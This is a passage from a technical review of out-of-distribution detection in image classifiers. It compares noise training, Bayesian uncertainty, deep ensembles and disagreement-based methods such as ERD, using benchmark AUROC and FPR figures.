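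The unscaled noise images were also harder to detect than the near-OOD classes, even though they were farther from the training images. With confidence as the score, the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 82.7% on smoothed noise and 85.6% on CIFAR-100. A network trained on CIFAR-100 had 67.2% on noise and 71.8% on CIFAR-10.

They then changed the training. In addition to the usual images, the network saw noise images, each altered slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and learned to give all classes equal probability on them. These are the AUROCs, in percent, before and after the change:

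| Training classes | OOD set | Ordinary training | With noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.0 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 72.0 |

Training on the noise images let the CIFAR-10 network detect house numbers almost perfectly but did not help it detect close classes. Classification error barely changed. Only the training differed, so the difference in detection is good evidence that overconfidence on some distant inputs and confusion with close classes have different causes. Learning to be unsure about images without recognisable objects doesn't teach a network how a leopard differs from a cat.

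The classroom photographs are neither clearly near nor clearly far. They show none of the training classes, but they have the edges, surfaces and lighting of ordinary photographs, and training on noise didn't help with them either. Hein and colleagues note that confidence was harder to reduce on images whose structure was more like that of the training images.

### What Bayesian uncertainty depends on

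Bayesian neural networks offer a more principled version of the intuition. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over networks before training, and update it with the training data. Deep ensembles are often justified as an approximation to this procedure, so if the exact procedure produced high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, a good enough ensemble should too.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that a Bayesian network's uncertainty needn't be higher on inputs unlike its training data. The uncertainty at a new input depends on which functions are likely under the prior, and common network designs produce priors under which uncertainty doesn't follow the distribution of the training inputs.

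The reason is easiest to see with a Gaussian process, the form that many Bayesian networks take when their layers become infinitely wide. A Gaussian process has a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. After one exact observation at x₁, the remaining variance at x is

Var(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

Suppose the only observation is at x₁ = 1. With the kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the variance is 0 at the observation, 0.63 at x = 2 and almost 1 at x = 5, so uncertainty rises with distance, as the intuition suggests. With the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, the variance is x² − x² = 0 everywhere. This kernel allows only straight lines through the origin, and a single point determines such a line, so exact Bayesian inference leaves no uncertainty at any distance.

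The kernels of real networks are less extreme than the straight-line example. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) found that the kernels of common architectures led to uncertainty unsuited to OOD detection. Networks of ordinary width gave consistent results when the Bayesian average was approximated with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method.

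D'Angelo and Henning also argue that detection may trade off against generalisation. For example, if the true function is a line through the origin, the straight-line kernel predicts best far from the data, even though its predictions never become uncertain.

These results show that Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that deep ensembles will detect distant inputs. Published AUROCs show that deep ensembles often do well on most far-OOD sets, but that success must come from the particular networks and datasets.

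### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues conclude from such failures that neither uncertainty scores nor feature distances measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. An uncertainty score measures whether the network is unsure which known label to assign, and a feature distance measures whether the features are unusual. The network can be unsure about a familiar image, such as the cat in the truck, and sure about an unfamiliar one, such as the leopard. On this view, ensembles only improve the measure of label uncertainty, and better scores of the same kind still can't measure whether the distribution is different.

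In one experiment, adding a class for "anything else" and training it on examples helped a network detect new classes only when they resembled those examples. The network was trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since these resemble cups, but couldn't reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

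Training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure on a large set of other images improved its detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%. Both experiments test these remedies directly by changing the training, and neither supports a general fix.

A score that measures uncertainty rather than unfamiliarity can still be useful, because the two are correlated on most benchmarks. This is why MSP usually scores well above 50%. Li and colleagues accept that current methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their examples of complete failure mostly come from networks with two or three training classes, where there is little pressure to learn detailed features. A network with 1,000 classes has to separate many kinds of animal, so it is less likely to treat a leopard as a generic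 furry animal. Li and colleagues' results on ImageNet-OOD show that the problem is milder at that scale but persists.

A second reply concerns the question they would prefer to ask. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image x is OOD depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and the numerator requires some idea of what OOD images look like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than guessing without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. The right question is therefore also unanswerable from ID data alone, and every detector has to rely on some assumption about what is missing from its training set. An ordinary ensemble assumes that its members will be unsure about new classes or make different mistakes on them, and the leopard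 is hard because it can violate both assumptions.

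## Ensembles altered to detect close new classes

The two main ways to improve on an ordinary ensemble are to apply a stronger detector, such as energy or nearest neighbours, to the existing members, or to change the training so that the members disagree about new classes. Only changing the training can give a network a feature it lacked, such as one that responds to a leopard's rosettes.

### Equally accurate networks that detect differently

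Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-1K with different random seeds. Their accuracies ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%, but they differed widely in how well they detected OOD images. The table gives the lowest and highest FPR@95 among them, in percent. ID is the positive class, so each figure is the share of OOD images that the detector accepted as ID.

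| Detector | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.68 to 60.97 | 64.41 to 67.85 |
| Energy | 52.86 to 60.92 | 49.93 to 53.56 |
| GradNorm | 66.85 to 77.07 | 63.30 to 66.83 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.43 to 93.31 | 43.56 to 65.21 |
| RankFeat | 46.58 to 84.70 | 22.48 to 49.89 |

RankFeat treats an image's features as a matrix, removes the matrix's largest component, and computes energy from the resulting logits. On iNaturalist, it clearly beat energy on the fifth network, at 46.58% against 60.92%, but lost by more on the fourth, at 84.70% against 53.31%. Which method looked better therefore depended on which of these networks was tested.

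The most extreme case comes from ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.62% with one network and 44.85% with another on iSUN, a set of scene photographs. This version of the detector combines several layers with weights fitted to a random sample of training images and altered copies of them, so some of the variation may come from the fitting.

These results affect how much to trust OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K scores, which come from a single ResNet-50. Fang and colleagues also trained five ResNet-50s. On iNaturalist, energy's AUROC ranged from 88.90% to 89.64% and MSP's from 86.87% to 87.95%, so energy's lead doesn't depend on the seed. RankFeat's AUROC ranged from 46.77% to 72.18%. A gap of several points between two detectors that use ordinary logits is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but detectors that work on the features need testing on more than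 one network.

### Averaging logits

Fang and colleagues compute an ensemble's energy score by averaging the members' logits for each class and then taking the energy of the averages. Xia and Bouganis instead compute each member's energy and then average the energies. The two methods give different scores.

Let E_m be member m's energy, Ē the average of those energies, and v̄_k the average logit for class k. The softmax formula gives log p_mk = v_mk + E_m. Averaging this over the members gives

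log g_k = v̄_k + Ē

where g_k is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for class k. Solving for v̄_k and putting it into the energy formula gives

E(v̄) = Ē − log(g₁ + … + g_K)

The geometric means sum to 1 if all members give the same probabilities, and to less than 1 otherwise. The last term is therefore zero when the members agree completely and raises the score when they differ. The energy computed from averaged logits is the members' average energy plus a measure of their disagreement, just as the ensemble's entropy is their average entropy plus disagreement.

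If two members of an ensemble that classifies cats and dogs give an image the logits (8, 0) and (0, 8), each has an energy of about −8, so the average energy is also about −8 and the image looks familiar. Averaging the logits first gives (4, 4), which has an energy of −4.69, so the image looks less familiar. If both members had given (8, 0), the energy would be about −8 whether the energies or the logits were averaged.

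Fang and colleagues average logits for MSP too, whereas a standard deep ensemble averages probabilities. Averaging logits lets a confident member outweigh an unsure one. Suppose there are two classes, cat being the first, and two members with logits of (8, 0) and (0, 0). Averaging their probabilities gives 75% for cat, while averaging their logits gives (4, 0), or 98%.

Fang and colleagues compared their method, which averages the networks' logits before scoring, with ZODE, which scores each network separately and then combines the results as p-values. With four DenseNets and the energy score, the order made little difference to mean AUROC over four OOD sets, which was 89.01% for averaging first and 88.65% for ZODE. The difference in FPR@95 was larger, with 50.59% for averaging first and 56.79% for ZODE. With MSP, averaging first had the better FPR@95, but ZODE had the better AUROC.

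### Averaging features

For Mahalanobis distance and KNN, Fang and colleagues average the members' feature vectors for each image:

f̄(x) = (1/M) × (f₁(x) + … + f_M(x))

They do the same for the training images. For Mahalanobis distance, they compute the class means and the covariance from the averaged features. For KNN, they scale each averaged vector to length 1 and measure its distance from the averaged vectors of the training images.

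It is surprising that this works at all, because the features of separately trained networks don't line up. The 17th feature may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another. A short calculation suggests why it can work anyway. Let d_m be the difference between a test image's features and a training image's features in member m. The squared distance between the averaged features is

(1/M²) × (Σ_m ‖d_m‖² + Σ_{m≠n} d_m·d_n)

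If the differences point in unrelated directions, the products in the second sum will usually be small, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The remaining term is the members' average squared distance divided by M, so averaging the features ranks images in almost the same order as averaging the members' squared distances.

Joining the feature vectors end to end would avoid the second sum but make the vectors longer. It would also allow members of different designs, whose feature vectors may differ in length. Fang and colleagues couldn't apply KNN or Mahalanobis distance to a mixed ensemble because of this difference in length.

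### Gains on distant images

Each cell gives the AUROC (%) of a single network, then that of the ensemble, both averaged over the OOD sets. The CIFAR-10 ensembles have eight members and the ImageNet ensembles have four.

| Networks | Energy | Mahalanobis | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.15 / 93.30 | 79.81 / 88.10 | 92.24 / 92.79 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.01 / 95.88 | 86.87 / 87.93 | 94.68 / 96.46 |
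| DenseNet-121, ImageNet-1K | 86.61 / 88.96 | 67.60 / 76.21 | not tested |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | 86.75 / 88.81 | 58.04 / 58.67 | not tested |

Energy improved by two to three points with every kind of network. Mahalanobis distance gained more than eight points in two cases and about one point or less in the others. KNN made a small overall gain on ResNet-18, but its AUROC on LSUN's scenes fell from 93.81% to 91.05%. On the Wide ResNet, its average AUROC rose on all five OOD sets.

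An ensemble could also outperform its best member. On iNaturalist, an ensemble of four DenseNets with RankFeat had an average FPR@95 of 40.92%, compared with 46.58% for the best of the five networks. With energy, the figures were 49.23% and 52.86%. On SUN, a scene dataset, the best single network with RankFeat did better than the ensemble.

The paper also emphasises that ensembles are more stable. For RankFeat on iNaturalist, the standard deviation of FPR@95 fell from 13.98 points to 5.41. But the four-member ensembles all came from the same five networks, so any two of them shared at least three members. Just averaging random sets of four of the five single-network figures would cut the spread to about a quarter. Ensembles trained from fresh seeds would probably vary more than this comparison suggests. The overlap doesn't affect the improvement in the average, since averaging the networks'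 separate results would leave the average unchanged.

Fang and colleagues also built ensembles by adding small random changes to one trained network's weights, and these did clearly worse than ensembles of independently trained networks. Using different architectures brought little extra benefit. A ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 combined with energy gained about 1.6 points of AUROC over the average of the two networks alone, the same as pairs of DenseNets did, but the comparison included only one mixed pair.

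An ensemble did not always outperform a larger single network. Three DenseNets, which together have slightly fewer parameters than one ResNet-50, had an AUROC of 88.72% using the energy score, compared with 86.75% for the ResNet-50. But on CIFAR-10, a single Wide ResNet had 94.01%, while three ResNet-18s of similar total size had 92.38%. Training the three DenseNets took about 183 hours on four GPUs, compared with 49 for the ResNet-50, whereas the Wide ResNet took longer to train than the three ResNet-18s.

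Choosing the right score could also matter more than adding a network. On a transformer, the energy score's AUROC rose from 73.88% with one network to 79.29% with two, but MSP reached 83.56% with one.

All of this evidence concerns far-out-of-distribution images. The ImageNet tests leave out SSB-hard and NINCO and use iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, which show plants, scenery and patterns. The CIFAR-10 tests use house numbers, scenes and patterns. The closest evidence on similar classes is the 1.64-point gain that Xia and Bouganis got by averaging energy on Near-ImageNet-200.

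The paper proves that an ensemble of linear classifiers loses less (transformed) accuracy on shifted data than its members do on average. The shifted data still belong to the original two classes, so the result concerns covariate shift, not the detection of new classes. The proof also assumes that the members' weights point in nearly the same direction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ensembles benefit from members that differ.

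### Training members to disagree on unlabelled images

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, by Alexandru Țifrea, Eric Stavarache and Fanny Yang, assumes that a system has a batch of unlabelled images that may include new classes. Their example is a hospital that collects X-rays all week and then checks them for signs of a new disease.

The ERD method starts with a classifier trained on the labelled images and makes several copies of it. For each copy, it picks a different arbitrary label and gives that label to every image in the unlabelled batch. With a cat-and-dog classifier, all the unlabelled images would be labelled "cat" for one copy and "dog" for another. Each copy then trains further on both the correctly labelled and the arbitrarily labelled images.

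Suppose the unlabelled batch contains cats, dogs and leopards. The copy trained to label them all as dogs gets conflicting labels for cats, because the labelled set contains thousands of correctly labelled cats. Nothing in the labelled set conflicts with labelling leopards as dogs. To label leopards as dogs and still label cats as cats, the copy has to use a feature that distinguishes leopards from cats, such as rosettes.

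Stopping training at the right time keeps the copies from disagreeing about everything. Networks tend to learn consistent labels before contradictory ones, so ERD stops training when accuracy on a separate set of labelled ID images is highest. In one run on house numbers, the copies learned the arbitrary label early for the new digits but much later for the familiar ones, and accuracy began to fall after seven passes through the data.

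ERD then scores an image by the average distance between pairs of members:

score = average over pairs (m, n) of ½ Σ_k |p_mk − p_nk|

This distance is 0 when two members assign identical probabilities and 1 when they assign all their probability to different classes. If two members assign the probabilities (0.05, 0.95) and (0.02, 0.98) to a dog photograph, the distance is 0.03. If they assign (0.95, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.90) to a leopard photograph, it is 0.85.

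Ensemble entropy can fail badly on these altered members. If five members are each certain of a different class, their ensemble entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. If all five spread their probability evenly over the same ten classes for an ordinary photograph, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, so the ordinary photograph gets the higher out-of-distribution score. The pairwise distance is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. With five-member ERD ensembles trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN, entropy had an AUROC of 36% and pairwise distance had 100%.

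### Results on held-out classes

The near-OOD tests hold out half of one dataset's classes. The table compares five ordinary members with three ERD members of the same design, and with a single classifier trained to separate the labelled images from the unlabelled batch. The AUROCs are in percent:

| Known classes | New classes | Ordinary ensemble | Labelled-or-unlabelled classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
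| SVHN, digits 0 to 4 | Digits 5 to 9 | 92 | 81 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | Other 5 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | Other 50 | 78 | 66 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 84 | 100 | 100 |

ERD beat the ordinary ensemble by three to nine points on the close classes. On the CIFAR-10 split, when both detectors had to catch 95% of the new-class images, ERD wrongly flagged 43% of familiar images, compared with 61% for the ordinary ensemble. That is a large improvement, but 43% would still be too many for most uses.

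The gains on distant images were at least as large: eight points for CIFAR-10 and sixteen for CIFAR-100. Although ERD was designed for close classes, it detected distant ones almost perfectly and still made many errors on close ones. The CIFAR-100 split improved by only three points, about as much as an ordinary ensemble gains over a single network on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100.

Using more members and training them longer improved detection. Training five members from scratch, instead of starting from an existing classifier, raised the AUROC to 96% on the CIFAR-10 split and 85% on the CIFAR-100 split. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better, at 97% and 90%, probably because its pretraining had covered similar objects. On the SVHN split, where that pretraining was less relevant, the transformer reached 89%, while the ERD members trained from scratch reached 96%.

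The evidence for the hospital example is mixed. On a benchmark of medical images, ERD's average AUROC was 91%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. But on one task where the known and new conditions came from the same collection of X-rays, its AUROC was 46%, and the version with longer training reached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

### What the unlabelled batch gives away

The comparison between ERD and an ordinary ensemble is uneven. In the main experiments, half of the unlabelled batch belonged to the new classes, and the test images came from the same classes in the same proportions. ERD had therefore trained on thousands of images from the new classes before it was tested, although none were labelled as new. Ordinary ensembles and most post-hoc detectors use no such images.

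The classifier that learned to separate the labelled images from the unlabelled batch is a fairer comparison because it had the same data as ERD. ERD beat it by 14 points on the SVHN split, 4 on the CIFAR-10 split and 15 on the CIFAR-100 split, so the method adds something beyond access to the batch. It is harder to estimate how much of ERD's lead over an ordinary ensemble comes from that access.

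Access to the batch also lets ERD detect differences unrelated to new classes. CIFAR-10v2 is a later collection of images of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and both collections are ID under OpenOOD's rules. ERD still distinguished them with an AUROC of 76%, and the version trained from scratch reached 91%. ERD's AUROC of 91% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 may partly reflect such differences between collections, which don't affect the tests that split one dataset.

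ERD needs a batch with at least a few images of the new class, so Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang describe it as unsuitable for real-time detection and for cases where outliers are very rare. It worked over a broad range of proportions of new-class images, and also when the test images of the new classes were corrupted versions of those in the batch. But its training does not push the members to disagree about a class that resembles nothing in the batch. Adapting to a new batch took about five minutes on two GPUs in their tests.

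### Why forced disagreement can lower accuracy

When two members give different answers for the same ID image, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the ID images, their average error rate on ID images is therefore at least d/2. For example, two members that disagree on 20% of ID images have an average error rate of at least 10%. Disagreement on ID images also causes more false alarms, because the detector uses disagreement as a sign that an image is OOD.

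ERD would run into this problem without early stopping. In the CIFAR-10 split, each class has about 4,000 labelled images and 500 unlabelled ones. Suppose a member whose arbitrary label was "cat" memorised that label for every unlabelled image, then gave each new photograph the label of the most similar training image. It would call about 11% of familiar photographs of other classes "cat", because 500 of the 4,500 training images in each class would carry that label. A real system can still use the original classifier to classify images, so the main harm would be false alarms.

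Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network. The proof assumes that the images form separate clusters and that arbitrary wrong labels make up only a small share of each cluster. With five classes, the largest share it allows is 6.25%, well below the 11% in their experiment. The method also works outside the conditions of the proof, but the proof doesn't explain why it works there.

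The assumption about clusters matters more for close classes. If leopards lie in the same cluster as cats, labelling leopards as dogs looks like another mistake in the labels, and stopping early would prevent the network from learning it. ERD can create useful disagreement only if the network can separate the new class from the known classes more easily than it can memorise the arbitrary labels on familiar images. This condition is hardest to meet for close classes, which ERD was meant to detect.

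### Disagreement without outside images

Pagliardini and colleagues (*Agree to Disagree*, 2023) also train members to agree on ID images and disagree on a separate set of OOD images. Like ERD, this approach needs images that an ordinary ensemble doesn't have, so any lead over one may partly come from the extra data.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* replaces the extra images with blurred copies of the training images. The researchers chose blur after testing several alterations on an ordinary ensemble of five spiking transformers trained on satellite images. Average ensemble entropy was 0.08 on the unaltered images, 0.10 after a quarter turn, 0.65 with added noise and 0.75 with strong blur. Disagreement rose from 0.02 on unaltered images to 0.29 with strong blur. Blur also preserved the broad layout of each scene, which noise distorted.

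The method takes a trained network, freezes everything except the output layers, and attaches five new output heads. In each training step it blurs about 30% of the images. The heads learn the correct labels on the clear images and earn a reward for differing on the blurred ones:

loss = cross-entropy on clear images − 0.3 × disagreement on blurred images

Disagreement here is the same quantity as the disagreement term in the decomposition of ensemble entropy. The cross-entropy term excludes blurred images, so the loss does not directly penalize the heads for misclassifying them.

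Each head adds about 0.1 million parameters to a network of 12.5 million. An ensemble of three such networks, each with five heads, matched or beat an ordinary five-member ensemble on UCM and AID with about 38% fewer parameters. This is a fairer comparison than ERD's because both systems learn only from the labelled training images.

This may not help much with close classes. All the heads on one network receive the same frozen features, so they can't separate leopards from cats if those features don't. A sharp photograph of a leopard also doesn't look much like a blurred photograph of a cat, so heads that learned to disagree about blurred images may still agree about the leopard.

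Rewarding disagreement on blurred images could also reduce robustness. The heads learn to treat a blurry image of a known class, such as a dog, as suspect, which OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting counts as an error. The evaluation covers only satellite and other overhead images. Full-spectrum tests with SSB-hard and NINCO as the OOD sets would show whether the training helps with close classes or mainly makes the detector more sensitive to blur.
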